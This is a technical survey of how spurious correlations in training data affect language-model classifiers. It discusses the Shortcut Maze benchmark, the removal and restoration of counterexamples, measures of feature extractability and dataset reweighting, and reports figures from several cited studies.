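For some shortcuts, the benchmark includes a third test on the unmodified texts, which helps separate the effect of losing a cue from the effect of reversing it. The table shows BERT's accuracy on Yelp with "honestly" as the shortcut.

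| λ in training | Ordinary test | Unmodified reviews | Reversed test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 61.4% | 61.0% | 58.6% |
| 0.8 | 62.8% | 59.1% | 54.2% |
| 1.0 | 63.4% | 54.0% | 36.4% |

At the strongest bias setting, removing the word "honestly" from the reviews accounts for 9.4 points of the 27.0-point drop, and reversing its association with the rating accounts for the other 17.6. On the emotions data, almost all of the drop comes from reversal: accuracy was 91.4% on the ordinary test, 88.8% on unmodified comments and 20.3% on the reversed test. If future texts lacked the cue, accuracy would fall far less than the reversed test suggests. The split between removal and reversal is approximate for the reviews, because the absence of "honestly" is itself a cue for a low rating, and all the unmodified reviews lack it.

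### Larger models did not always do better

Zhou and colleagues also fine-tuned three open language models from 2023 and 2024: Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, Llama 2 with 13 billion, and Llama 3 with 8 billion. BERT, by comparison, has 110 million. This table shows how many percentage points accuracy drops from the ordinary test to the reversed one at $\lambda=1$.

| Shortcut and dataset | BERT | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B |
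|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category, emotions | 57.8 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Synonym, Yelp | 18.7 | 7.6 | 9.6 | 1.1 |
| Synonym, emotions | 40.8 | 11.8 | 2.7 | 27.0 |
| Author, Yelp | 27.1 | 5.6 | 10.6 | 9.9 |
| Author, emotions | 55.0 | 44.7 | 35.4 | 57.2 |
| Concept correlation, beer | 21.7 | 2.4 | 9.1 | 27.8 |

The Llama models were barely affected by the country or city in the opening sentence, which had badly misled BERT. They were much less reliable when the shortcut was writing that imitated an author. On the beer reviews, Llama 3's accuracy on the reversed test was 50.1%, lower than BERT's 69.5% and lower than that of either Llama 2 model. Zhou and colleagues suggest that better models may detect subtle features more easily, and so be more likely to rely on them.

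Another explanation for the beer result is that aroma and palate ratings are fully confounded at $\lambda=1$. When Zhou and colleagues gave one review in five a chance of a different aroma rating, Llama 3's gap shrank from 27.8 points to 0.1, while BERT's was still 5.6. Llama 3 therefore seems to have used counterexamples better than BERT, and to have done worse only when there were none.

The ranking of individual models is uncertain because the gap for Llama 3 on these beer reviews had a standard deviation of about 13 points across training runs. The models were also trained differently. Fine-tuning changed all of BERT's parameters, while the Llama models used QLoRA, which trains a small set of added weights.

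The reported 55.7-point drop in Llama 2 13B's accuracy on the reversed test for "honestly" on Yelp should not count as evidence, because two of the model's other reported scores are incompatible. These are 72.7% on the ordinary test and 17.6% on unmodified reviews. About half of the ordinary test reviews have no inserted word and are the same in both sets. The model could have gained at most 17.6 points from these and about 50 from the rest, for a total of about 67.6%. The scores probably come from different training runs, or one of them is an error.

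The choice of measure also affects some comparisons. Zhou and colleagues compare the Llama models mainly by macro F1, which combines precision and recall into a score for each class and averages those scores. For formal and casual Yelp reviews, Llama 3 drops 25.1 points in macro F1 but only 8.6 in accuracy. This large a difference is surprising because the Yelp classes are equally common. A few answers outside the five ratings could cause it if the calculation treated them as extra classes with a score of zero.

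### Concepts in natural reviews

Every Yelp and emotions shortcut in the benchmark required inserting or rewriting text. In *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) instead changed only which texts the training set included. They had ChatGPT mark whether each text mentioned a concept such as food or service. Among the texts that did, they kept only those with the more common kind of label. In the biased version of the restaurant-review dataset CeBaB, for example, every review that mentions food is positive, while the other reviews remain mixed.

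They measured bias by comparing accuracy with and without the concept for each label:

$$\text{bias}=(A_{+,c}-A_{+,\text{no }c})-(A_{-,c}-A_{-,\text{no }c})$$

Suppose a classifier correctly labels 95% of positive reviews that mention food and 90% of other positive reviews. For negative reviews, the figures are 80% and 90%. The classifier's bias is (95 − 90) − (80 − 90) = 15 points, so a mention of food pushes it towards "positive". With more than two labels, the measure averages over pairs of labels.

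The table compares training on the original data with training on the biased data. Accuracy is measured on texts that mention the concept, with the labels balanced.

| Concept and dataset | DistilBERT, bias | DistilBERT, accuracy | Llama 2 7B, bias | Llama 2 7B, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food, CeBaB | −0.7 → 14.9 | 74.1% → 58.1% | 3.0 → 3.7 | 75.6% → 65.1% |
| Service, CeBaB | −0.3 → 13.1 | 74.5% → 61.6% | −3.4 → 3.1 | 75.2% → 67.2% |
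| Food, Yelp | 3.4 → 3.9 | 97.1% → 97.6% | 2.6 → 2.6 | 98.8% → 98.8% |
| Music, film reviews | 12.1 → 8.3 | 88.9% → 89.3% | 5.4 → 6.7 | 95.7% → 96.2% |
| History, yes/no questions | 5.2 → 50.6 | 57.9% → 55.2% | 0.8 → 2.7 | 80.4% → 78.8% |

These results mostly fit the ideal predictor's behaviour. Yelp reviews here have only two labels, and their sentiment is so clear that a mention of food adds little. CeBaB has five labels and is harder, so the concept matters more. DistilBERT did little better than chance on the yes/no questions, and its bias was very large. Llama 2 could answer about 80% of the same questions, and its bias barely changed.

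Accuracy can also hide a shortcut. In the history row, DistilBERT's bias rose by 45 points while its accuracy fell by less than three, because answering "yes" more often gave it more correct answers to some questions and more wrong answers to others. Its bias for music unexpectedly fell when the data became more skewed, so changes of a few points may be chance.

Filtering also removes training examples and changes the class balance. After the CeBaB food filter, Llama 2's accuracy on reviews that do not mention food fell from 74.0% to 62.0%, a larger drop than on reviews that do. Its measured bias hardly changed. Much of the lost accuracy may therefore come from the smaller training set or the missing negative reviews rather than from a food shortcut.

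Newer models can also learn spurious correlations. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on reviews in which mentions of ambiance correlated with a particular sentiment, then testing it with the correlation reversed. Training with the correlation lowered accuracy on this test. The prompts also contained concept tags, which made the correlation easier to learn, so the result may overstate the effect in ordinary reviews.

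Zhou, Xu and colleagues repeated their comparison by giving GPT-3.5 eight labelled reviews in a prompt. In the biased prompts, the four reviews that mentioned a concept had one sentiment and the four that did not had the other. For food in CeBaB, bias rose from 0.7 with balanced prompts to 3.2 with biased ones. For shoe size in Amazon reviews, it changed from 1.0 to −2.6, in the direction of the prompt's bias. But for food on Yelp, it fell from 3.0 to 1.7. Average accuracy on texts with the concept dropped only from 76.8% to 76.4%. For shoe style, the bias was already 11.6 with balanced prompts, so most of it must have come from the model or the reviews.

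### Toxic comments at four levels of bias

Han, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Surface Structure*, varied their training data in a way that corresponds more closely to the bias strength $p$. They fine-tuned Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on comments from CivilComments. The majority group contains toxic comments that mention an identity and harmless comments that do not, and the minority group contains toxic comments without an identity and harmless comments with one. Each training set had 4,526 comments, of which the majority group made up 50%, 70%, 90% or 100%.

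They tested the two groups separately, using 200 comments from each. As well as accuracy, they measured how much the answers depended on meaning. Starting from comments the model had labelled correctly, they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrite each one in two ways. One rewrite changed the correct label, and the other kept it. They then calculated

$$\text{ADCE}=\text{share of answers changed by the first}-\text{share changed by the second}$$

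where ADCE stands for approximated direct causal effect. If 70% of answers change when the meaning does and 20% change when only the wording does, the ADCE is 0.5. A model that labels every comment with an identity toxic will keep its answer when a rewrite removes the abuse but leaves the identity in place, so its ADCE will be low.

On the majority group, accuracy stayed high as the bias grew, but ADCE fell. On the minority group, the two measures followed the same trend. High accuracy on aligned examples therefore did not reveal that the model was relying less on meaning. Similarly, the ideal predictor's accuracy on aligned examples rises when it switches to the shortcut.

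Adding majority examples strengthened the bias but also made the training labels more clear-cut. Toxic comments in the majority group had toxicity scores above 0.8 and harmless ones had scores below 0.2, whereas the minority group used a single cutoff of 0.5. The majority test comments are therefore probably easier to classify too. A fairer series would use the same range of scores for both groups.

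### When the model writes an answer

More spurious data does not always lower accuracy. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared training sets with 10% and 90% spurious examples. The models wrote responses to mathematics problems, questions about documents and instructions with constraints, so the results may not carry over to classifiers, which choose from fixed labels.

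They trained three Llama models, with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, using three methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches a model to reproduce good answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers and makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) learns from answers marked individually as good or bad. The table gives accuracy, averaged over the three models, with 10% and then 90% spurious training data.

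| Task and pattern in the good answers | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, answer always between 1 and 5 | 53.8% → 64.3% | 78.7% → 77.9% | 80.0% → 75.1% |
| Mathematics, always contains certain common words | 55.1% → 56.7% | 77.5% → 78.1% | 80.2% → 80.7% |
| Documents, always contains a date | 39.9% → 42.3% | 31.1% → 30.2% | 30.4% → 31.7% |
| Documents, answer always late in the passage | 43.9% → 32.0% | 30.5% → 30.1% | 30.2% → 29.0% |
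| Documents, always "no answer" | 46.5% → 10.8% | 30.9% → 28.4% | 30.7% → 20.0% |

Across all nine kinds of spurious data and three methods, average accuracy fell in 12 of 27 comparisons, rose in 13 and stayed the same in two. Six of these comparisons come from instruction tasks on which every method scored below 15%, so they are weak evidence.

The kind of pattern in the training data matters more than the share of examples that contain it. A model that learns to include a date can still answer the question correctly, and the test does not penalise the date, but a model that learns to reply "no answer" cannot answer correctly. The "no answer" pattern resembles an extreme class imbalance more than a spurious correlation, because it makes one response far too common. The rise for SFT on restricted mathematics answers has no clear explanation. In Shuieh and colleagues' example, the problem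 ends with an extra division that brings the result into the range, so the biased data may also have provided useful practice with longer calculations.

DPO's stable accuracy on most tasks is weak evidence that it resists shortcuts. It scored between 30% and 31% in nearly every document setting, whatever the pattern, which suggests training changed the model little. SFT made three passes over the data at a higher learning rate, while DPO and KTO made one. Shuieh and colleagues also report no scores for the models before this training, so the effect of the method can't be separated from the amount of training.

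### Comparing the designs

| Design | Levels of bias | What else changed | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut Maze | λ = 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 | How common the cue was | Ordinary and reversed |
| CivilComments series | 50%, 70%, 90%, 100% | How clear-cut the labels were | Aligned and conflicting groups |
| Concept filtering | Original and filtered | Amount of data, class balance | With and without the concept |
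| Post-training study | 10% and 90% | Content of the good answers | Broader than training, not reversed |

The *Shortcut Maze* gives the best evidence that stronger bias causes larger failures, because it kept the number of texts and their labels fixed. However, its cues are less realistic. In the category experiment, every text opens with a sentence built from the same template. A2R, a method that selects the sentences relevant to the label, showed a gap of only 0.4 points with that shortcut on Yelp. Its gap was 29.8 points, larger than BERT's, when the shortcut was formal or casual style, which runs through the whole review.

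The rewritten texts are closer to real differences in style, but rewriting may also change the opinion. GPT-4 rated how well the formal Yelp reviews kept the original attitude, and the average was 4.1 out of 5, where 4 means "75% similar". If formal rewriting softens praise, five-star reviews are worded less strongly in the ordinary test than in the reversed one, and the gap between the two tests no longer measures the shortcut alone. Concept filtering avoids this problem by using natural reviews, and bias-amplified splits avoid it by removing counterexamples from existing data.

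The drop in accuracy also depends on how far the test departs from the training data. With texts of varying clarity and a bias strength of 0.9, the ideal predictor scores 93% on an ordinary test, 74% on an evenly split one and 54% on a reversed one. For any classifier with fixed accuracies on aligned and conflicting examples, the evenly split score is halfway between the other two, so reversing the correlation lowers accuracy twice as much as removing it. The small losses in the post-training study therefore can't be compared directly with the large ones in the *Shortcut Maze*.

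None of these studies has enough levels of bias to locate a threshold. In most of the BERT experiments, the gap widened most between $\lambda=0.8$ and $\lambda=1$, as the last counterexamples disappeared, but the benchmark has no setting in between.

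## What happens when counterexamples are removed, and how many must be put back?

In the *Shortcut Maze* experiments, BERT's failures grew most as the last counterexamples to an artificial shortcut disappeared from the training data. Reif and Schwartz (2023), in *Fighting Bias with Bias*, looked for the same effect with biases found in existing datasets. They removed the training examples that seemed to contradict those biases, then tested models only on such examples. They prefer this to removing biases from a dataset, because that always leaves some subtle biases, which are harder to study.

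### Three ways to find the counterexamples

Nobody has a complete list of the shortcuts in a real dataset, so Reif and Schwartz used a fine-tuned RoBERTa-base model to sort the examples. They call most examples "biased" and the rest "anti-biased", which correspond roughly to bias-aligned and bias-conflicting. They tried three methods:

- **Training dynamics.** After each pass over the data, they recorded the probability that the model gave to the correct label. The examples with the lowest average count as anti-biased, on the assumption that shortcuts make an example easy to learn.
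- **Partial input.** They did the same with a model that saw only the hypothesis, or only the first of two questions. Such a model can't do the task properly, so examples it gets right with confidence probably contain a giveaway.
- **Minority labels.** They grouped the examples into ten clusters by the model's internal vectors. If most pairs in a cluster are entailments, its neutral and contradictory pairs count as anti-biased. Standard clustering put few examples with different labels together, so they first trained a new model to predict provisional clusters instead of the task's labels, and clustered again.

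They applied these methods to MultiNLI, Adversarial NLI, Quora Question Pairs (QQP) and WANLI. The task in QQP is to say whether two questions have the same meaning. WANLI is an NLI dataset written partly with a language model. The biased training splits kept 79–87% of the original examples.

### Accuracy without the counterexamples

The table shows RoBERTa-large's accuracy on the anti-biased test examples, first after training on all the data and then after training on the biased split.

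| Dataset | Training dynamics | Partial input | Minority labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 59.9% → 51.7% | 79.7% → 68.2% | 71.9% → 50.5% |
| QQP | 59.4% → 49.0% | 78.6% → 60.3% | 73.5% → 31.3% |
| WANLI | 19.7% → 13.7% | 59.5% → 43.5% | 60.2% → 25.8% |
| Adversarial NLI | 14.8% → 5.8% | 34.9% → 16.0% | 44.3% → 12.3% |

Averaged over these datasets and two models, RoBERTa-large and DeBERTa-large, accuracy fell by 10.1 points with training dynamics, 15.8 with partial input and 31.8 with minority labels. The smaller training sets don't explain these drops, because removing the same number of examples at random lowered RoBERTa-large's accuracy by about two points at most. The models also still learned the tasks. For example, RoBERTa-large's accuracy on the ordinary MultiNLI test fell only from 90.4% to 88.4%.

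The 31.3% on QQP is worse than random guessing between two labels. A rule that always predicted a cluster's most common label would get every example in that test set wrong, so the low score suggests that the model had learned a similar rule.

### Comparison with hand-made test sets

Reif and Schwartz conclude that their minority-label test sets are harder than HANS and PAWS, the hand-designed tests of word overlap, for models trained on the biased splits. That conclusion depends on which examples are averaged.

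| Test examples | Trained on all data | Trained on biased split |
|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI, anti-biased | 71.9% | 50.5% |
| HANS, all | 78.2% | 51.4% |
| HANS, not entailed | 56.5% | 2.9% |
| QQP, anti-biased | 73.5% | 31.3% |
| PAWS, all | 51.5% | 44.5% |
| PAWS, different meanings | 17.7% | 4.9% |

The automatic test sets contain only anti-biased examples, on which the overlap shortcut should fail, but the shortcut gives the right answer on the entailed half of HANS. If we compare only anti-biased examples, HANS and PAWS are much harder than the automatic test sets.

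The automatic sets cover more kinds of error than HANS, which exposes errors almost entirely on non-entailed pairs. On the MultiNLI set, accuracy fell for all three labels, from 51.4% to 45.1% for entailment, from 75.5% to 48.9% for neutral and from 77.8% to 57.6% for contradiction.

The HANS scores are also good evidence that the clusters capture a real shortcut. The clustering used no information about word overlap, yet removing the examples it selected reduced accuracy on non-entailed pairs from 56.5% to 2.9%. Removing the same number of examples at random left accuracy at 55.7%.

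### Hard and mislabelled examples

An example may be hard for a model to learn because the text is difficult or the label is wrong, and all three methods could select such examples as anti-biased. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 labels in a test set are wrong, and a method selects 210 examples, including all 100 mislabeled ones. A perfect classifier would then score only 52% on the selected examples.

This objection applies most strongly to the training-dynamics method. Even after training on all the data, RoBERTa-large scored 14.8% on the method's test set for Adversarial NLI and 19.7% for WANLI, well below the 33% expected from guessing. Choosing examples that a similar model got wrong would produce low scores regardless of why that model got them wrong.

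The drop in accuracy between full and biased training is better evidence than the low scores themselves, because both models are tested on the same examples. But it doesn't fully answer the objection, because removing anti-biased examples also removes difficult text from training. If annotators make consistent mistakes, it also removes the examples that would teach a model to reproduce those mistakes. A stronger control would remove examples that are equally difficult but agree with the shortcut. HANS avoids the labelling problem because templates determine its labels, but Reif and Schwartz report the comparison on HANS only for the minority-label split.

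### Putting the examples back

Reif and Schwartz next restored 10%, 20%, 35%, 50% and 70% of the anti-biased training examples that the minority-label method had removed. Restoring 20% closed about half of the gap. Accuracy then rose slowly, and at 70% it was still below the level reached with all the data.

On MultiNLI, the method had removed about 82,800 examples. Putting back 20% of them, about 16,600 examples or 5% of the new training set, recovered roughly 11 percentage points of accuracy. Putting back the remaining 66,200 recovered only about another 11 points, a quarter as much per example.

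Reif and Schwartz take this as a sign that models learn inefficiently from counterexamples. Alternatively, the examples may differ in kind, and a small random sample may cover only the common kinds. If one pattern occurs in 50 of the removed examples, a 20% sample will almost certainly include some of them. If it occurs in only five, the sample has a 33% chance of including none. Wrong labels among the restored examples would also slow the improvement.

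Two methods for reducing bias did little when the counterexamples were missing, because neither can emphasise examples that are no longer in the data. The first gives less weight to examples that are easy for a weak model, and the second trains only on the third of the examples for which a model's confidence varies most. On the MultiNLI test, the first raised accuracy from 50.5% to 50.7% and the second to 51.4%, compared with 71.9% for training on the full data. On QQP, the first raised accuracy from 31.3% to 33.1% and the second to 32.5%, compared with 73.5% for the full data.

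### A few hundred examples in MultiNLI and QQP

Pretrained models do better on HANS than models trained from scratch, and one might expect this to come from the variety of text they have read. Tu and colleagues traced the advantage to counterexamples in the fine-tuning data instead. MultiNLI contains 727 non-entailed pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. (McCoy and colleagues had counted 261, probably because they matched words differently.)

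Tu and colleagues removed non-entailed pairs from MultiNLI, starting with those that had the most overlap. Accuracy on HANS fell as they removed more. Once they had removed 6.4% of the training data, about 25,000 pairs, most of the pretrained models did little better than chance, as did models without pretraining. Removing the same number of pairs at random did not cause a comparable drop. Pretraining therefore seems to help a model generalise from a few counterexamples, but it does not replace them.

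When Tu and colleagues trained BERT on QQP together with other sentence-pair datasets, its accuracy on PAWS rose from 36.1% to 45.9%. They then removed 228 QQP pairs, just 0.06% of the dataset, in which the two questions had the same words but different meanings. Accuracy fell to 38.2%, whereas removing 228 random pairs lowered it only to 44.3%.

The number of counterexamples a model needs also depends on the pattern. When Tu and colleagues trained models directly on HANS examples, accuracy quickly reached 100%. With the same number of PAWS examples, 11,990, it reached only about 90%. HANS sentences average 9.2 words, while PAWS sentences average 20.7 and have more complex grammar.

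### How easily a model can extract each feature

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) asked in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* whether researchers can predict how many counterexamples a model will need. Because BERT can tell subjects from objects but still fails on HANS pairs that swap them, they proposed that a feature must be both present and easy to extract compared with the shortcut for a model to use it.

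They measure this with minimum description length (MDL), the number of bits needed to transmit a feature's labels to someone who already has the texts. The sender transmits the labels in blocks, and after each block both sides train a classifier on the labels sent so far. The classifier's predictions then make the next labels cheaper to send:

$$\text{MDL}=\sum_i -\log_2 p_i(y_i\mid x_i)$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the current classifier gives to the correct label $y_i$. A label costs one bit if the classifier is guessing between two options, but only 0.014 bits if it gives the right one a probability of 99%. A feature that the classifier learns quickly therefore has a low MDL. The relative extractability of the core feature is

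$$\frac{\text{MDL(shortcut)}}{\text{MDL(core feature)}}$$

and a value above 1 means that the core feature is the easier one.

Lovering and colleagues first trained a small network on 200,000 sequences of ten numbers. The shortcut was the presence of the number 2. When the core feature was the presence of the number 1, the ratio was about 1.26, and the network made no errors once counterexamples made up 0.1% of the data. When the core feature was that the first and last numbers matched, the ratio was about 0.001, and the network kept relying on the shortcut even when counterexamples were a large part of the data.

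They repeated the test with 20 pairs of features in English sentences generated from templates. In one pair, the core feature was whether the verb agreed with its subject, and the shortcut was a singular noun just before the verb. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wounds the handyman" is a counterexample, because it has the singular noun but is ungrammatical. For each pair, they found the smallest share of counterexamples at which a model classified sentences almost perfectly (an F-score above 0.99).

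Models needed fewer counterexamples when the core feature was relatively easy to extract. The rank correlation between the ratio and the share of counterexamples needed was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. For pairs with high ratios, models used the core feature even without counterexamples. The weaker correlations are imprecise because there were only 20 pairs. Lovering and colleagues also say they have not shown that extractability causes the difference. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extends the idea to models trained with rewards instead of labelled examples.

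### More pretraining, fewer counterexamples

Warstadt and colleagues also tested how many counterexamples their RoBERTa models needed to prefer a grammatical feature to a surface one. They replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the ambiguous training sentences with ones that fit only the grammatical rule. In a training set of 10,000 sentences, that is 10, 30 or 100.

| Words of pretraining | Share of counterexamples at which the grammatical rule began to win |
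|---|---|
| 1 million | The switch was still incomplete at 1% |
| 10 million or 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion (RoBERTa-base) | Already partly switched at 0% |

The number of counterexamples needed also varied between tasks. When the grammatical feature was an irregular past-tense verb and the surface feature was capitalisation, RoBERTa-base needed 10 counterexamples, while the models pretrained on 100 million and 1 billion words needed 100. The sentences came from templates, so real text would probably require more.

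### A cost in bits

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a theory that connects these results. They treat a trained network as if it were looking for the shortest description of its training labels. The description has two parts: the rule itself and the corrections needed where the rule predicts badly. Let $L$ be the number of bits needed to describe a rule and $D$ the average number of bits needed per example for corrections. The core feature gives the shorter total once the number of training examples exceeds

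$$N^*=\frac{L_{\text{core}}-L_{\text{shortcut}}}{D_{\text{shortcut}}-D_{\text{core}}}$$

For an invented example, suppose the core rule is always right but takes 4,000 more bits to describe than the shortcut.

| Bias strength | Correction cost of the shortcut, per example | Training examples needed | Counterexamples among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.469 bits | 8,500 | 850 |
| 0.95 | 0.286 bits | 14,000 | 700 |
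| 0.99 | 0.081 bits | 49,500 | 500 |
| 0.999 | 0.011 bits | 351,000 | 350 |

From the first row to the last, the share of counterexamples falls by a factor of 100, but the number needed falls only from 850 to 350. Rarer counterexamples are more surprising, so each one takes more bits to correct. For this idealised learner, the number of counterexamples is a better guide than their proportion.

In this theory, pretraining reduces the extra description length of the core rule, because the model already contains part of the description. That would explain why the better-pretrained models in Warstadt and colleagues' study needed fewer counterexamples. Marty and colleagues estimate a rule's description length with the same kind of sequential code that Lovering and colleagues used, so both papers treat a simple feature as one that a model learns from few examples.

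Their own tests used images of coloured digits and networks without pretraining. Across settings, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976, although the networks changed features gradually. More data did not always help. When the images also contained complicated watermarks that predicted the label better than the digit did, networks relied on the digit with a moderate amount of data but switched to the watermarks with more.

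### Small doses after training

Adding a few counterexamples can also help show why a model fails. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, took models that did badly on a challenge test and briefly trained them further on examples from it. If accuracy then rises on the challenge test and stays high on the original one, the original training data probably lacked such examples. If neither score changes, the weakness is probably in the model itself. A lower score on the original test suggests that the two datasets conflict.

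They tried this on NLI models that predate BERT, and found all three outcomes:

- **A gap in the data.** One challenge added "and true is true" to hypotheses, and another added "and false is not true". With 100 examples, one model closed over 90% of the gap on each, without losing much accuracy on MultiNLI.
- **A limit of the model.** Training on misspelled sentences barely helped, even for a version of the model that could read individual letters.
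- **A conflict.** On a test of numerical reasoning, 100 examples closed the whole gap but substantially reduced accuracy on MultiNLI.

The model in the third case had probably not learned arithmetic. Of the numerical examples, 35% had "more than" or "less than" in the hypothesis, and 95% of those were labelled neutral. Three simple rules could label over 80% of the test correctly. A small number of added examples can therefore teach a new shortcut, and a high score afterwards may not mean the model has learned the intended skill.

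*Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021), a study of inference from tables, later found a similar trade-off with a pretrained model. After training on 100 to 300 altered examples, RoBERTa-large improved on such examples but did worse on the original tests. *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* (2024) tries to refine the method for question answering, where overfitting to the challenge set is also a concern.

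Liu and colleagues' 100 examples were equivalent to less than 0.03% of the original training set in number, but they were the only data used in the second stage of training. They therefore can't be compared directly with 100 counterexamples mixed into MultiNLI.

### Count, proportion or variety?

The evidence that the variety of counterexamples matters is the most direct. Of the 727 counterexamples in MultiNLI, 85% belong to the general overlap type in HANS. Tu and colleagues' BERT scored 75.8% on that part of HANS, but 59.1% on the constituent part and 52.7% on the subsequence part, where guessing would score 50%. Training on several datasets raised the overlap score to 89.5%, but the subsequence score only to 53.1%. McCoy and colleagues' experiment with passives fits this pattern, since adding examples did not help with the kind left out.

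*Overcoming Spurious Correlations in NLP* (He, 2022) describes a test that varied the kinds of counterexample while keeping their number constant. The training data consisted of SNLI examples that people had edited to change the label. Accuracy on MultiNLI rose with more types of edit. Adding more edited examples without controlling their variety soon stopped helping. The edits also strengthened some existing correlations. For example, the share of examples with a negation word that were labelled contradiction rose from 52% to 66%.

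The effects of count and proportion are harder to separate because most of these experiments kept the size of the training set fixed, so adding counterexamples increased both. A direct test would keep the same 500 counterexamples and vary the number of bias-aligned examples. The compression theory predicts that count matters more, but none of these studies ran that test on text.

The evidence from larger and newer models is still limited. Shuieh and colleagues included a 70-billion-parameter model, but they compared 10% with 90% spurious data, which can't show how few counterexamples are enough. In the *Shortcut Maze* beer reviews, Llama 3 seemed to make better use of counterexamples than BERT.

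The closest recent test is Murray and colleagues' 2026 study of Tülu 3, a language model that writes answers instead of choosing labels. Only 220 of the roughly 940,000 prompts in its fine-tuning data teach the model who made it, yet it sometimes names its own developer as the maker of other companies' models. Those prompts are 0.02% of the data, but they are probably a large share of the prompts that ask who made an AI model. The effect of a set of examples may therefore depend on its share of similar examples rather than its share of the whole dataset.

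About 250 other training prompts ask when someone invented something they did not invent, and the correct response rejects the premise. After training on them, Tülu 3 also denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Murray and colleagues retrained the model with different numbers of these prompts and of matching questions about true inventions. Removing the false-invention prompts or adding true ones made the model reject fewer true premises, and it still rejected over 90% of false premises in every case.

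## Can a failure region be removed by rebalancing the data or changing the training?

Restoring counterexamples works only if someone has them. Developers who have only the skewed dataset can give more weight to the few counterexamples it contains, edit existing texts to make new ones, or change how they train the model.

### Balancing thousands of words at once

Balancing even one word is difficult when its counterexamples are rare. In SNLI, "nobody" occurs in 2,368 contradictions and 13 other examples. For contradictions to carry a third of the total weight, each of those 13 examples would need about 364 times the weight of each contradiction. This reweighting would also change how the other words in those examples correlate with the labels.

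Serrano and colleagues tried to balance thousands of words together. They searched for a weight for each training example that would satisfy this condition as nearly as possible for every word and every label:

$$\frac{\text{weight of examples with the word and the label}}{\text{weight of examples with the word}}=\frac{1}{K}$$

Here $K$ is the number of labels. In SNLI, the condition covered 3,866 words that occur at least 100 times. Reweighting reduced the average gap between the two sides from 0.057 to 0.040 in SNLI, from 0.154 to 0.047 in QQP, and from 0.042 to 0.012 in QNLI, a dataset about whether a sentence answers a question. In MultiNLI, where single words already had little bias, the gap rose from 0.022 to 0.084, so the researchers did not train models on the reweighted version.

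They then used a permutation test to look for bias in the trained classifiers. For each label, they took the 50 words most strongly linked to it, leaving out very common words such as "to". They divided the test examples containing these words into those with the word's usual label and those with another label. If a classifier doesn't rely on these words, its error rate should be about the same on both sets.

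Suppose a classifier gets 95 of 100 usual examples right and 12 of 20 unusual ones. If its 13 mistakes were spread randomly across all 120 examples, five or fewer would be on usual ones only about 0.01% of the time. This probability is the p-value, and one this small is strong evidence that the classifier really is more accurate on usual examples.

The table gives p-values for three RoBERTa-large models per dataset and for one LSTM, an older kind of network that the researchers trained from scratch.

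| Dataset | RoBERTa, original weights | RoBERTa, new weights | LSTM, original weights | LSTM, new weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | $10^{-35}$ to $10^{-23}$ | about $10^{-14}$ | $10^{-82}$ | $10^{-75}$ |
| QNLI | 0.006 to 0.05 | 0.26 to 0.76 | $10^{-61}$ | $10^{-10}$ |
| QQP | $10^{-26}$ to $10^{-17}$ | $10^{-19}$ to $10^{-5}$ | $10^{-638}$ | $10^{-762}$ |

Reweighting weakened the evidence of bias in the RoBERTa models, but that evidence remained very strong for SNLI and QQP. Pretraining can't be the only cause of the remaining bias, because the LSTMs were not pretrained and also remained biased after reweighting. On QQP, the evidence of bias in the LSTM grew stronger.

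A p-value measures the strength of the evidence for a gap in accuracy, not its size, so these results don't show how much bias was left. Examples with unusual labels may also be harder, or wrongly labelled. Serrano and colleagues cite the word "favorite", which usually makes an SNLI hypothesis neutral because a photo caption rarely reveals what someone likes best. A classifier that ignored the word could still do badly on the few odd examples that contain it and have another label.

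Serrano and colleagues suggest that extra weight may not help much because it adds no variety. The training data still contain only 13 examples in which "nobody" appears with another label, however heavily each is weighted. Reweighting also moved the label shares of two-word phrases further from those of the whole dataset. In a random sample of 200 phrases, the average gap grew from 0.059 to 0.122 in SNLI, from 0.134 to 0.173 in QNLI and from 0.215 to 0.224 in QQP. A classifier could relearn the old bias through such phrases.

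The researchers did not test whether their classifiers used the phrases. Uneven weights may also have caused some of the growth. If a phrase occurs in ten examples and one of them has most of the weight, the phrase will seem strongly linked to that example's label.

### What would be left in a perfectly balanced dataset?

A developer could go on to balance two-word phrases, then longer ones. Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that this process ends with nothing to learn. They start with a tiny training set in which every word appears equally often with both labels:

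| Phrase | Label |
|---|---|
| very good | Positive |
| very bad | Negative |
| not good | Negative |
| not bad | Positive |

A classifier can label all four word pairs correctly by learning what the words mean or by memorising the pairs. If it memorises them, it will probably call "not very good" positive, because that phrase contains "very good". Balancing the pairs as well would prevent this, but it would require examples in which "very good" is negative and "not good" is positive. The training set would then contain no information about what any phrase means.

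The same holds for longer texts, because a whole text is itself a combination of words. If someone balanced every combination up to the length of the longest text, each text would go equally often with every label:

$$P(\text{label}\mid\text{whole text})=\frac{1}{K}$$

The best reply is that developers don't need to balance everything. Putting the same number of reviews in each of the four cells of the beer-review table would remove the correlation between style and sentiment, and the opinion in each review would still determine its label. Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that balancing can remove some spurious correlations and improve performance on new data. They leave open whether any dataset could be free of all such correlations and still be usable to train a model for the task.

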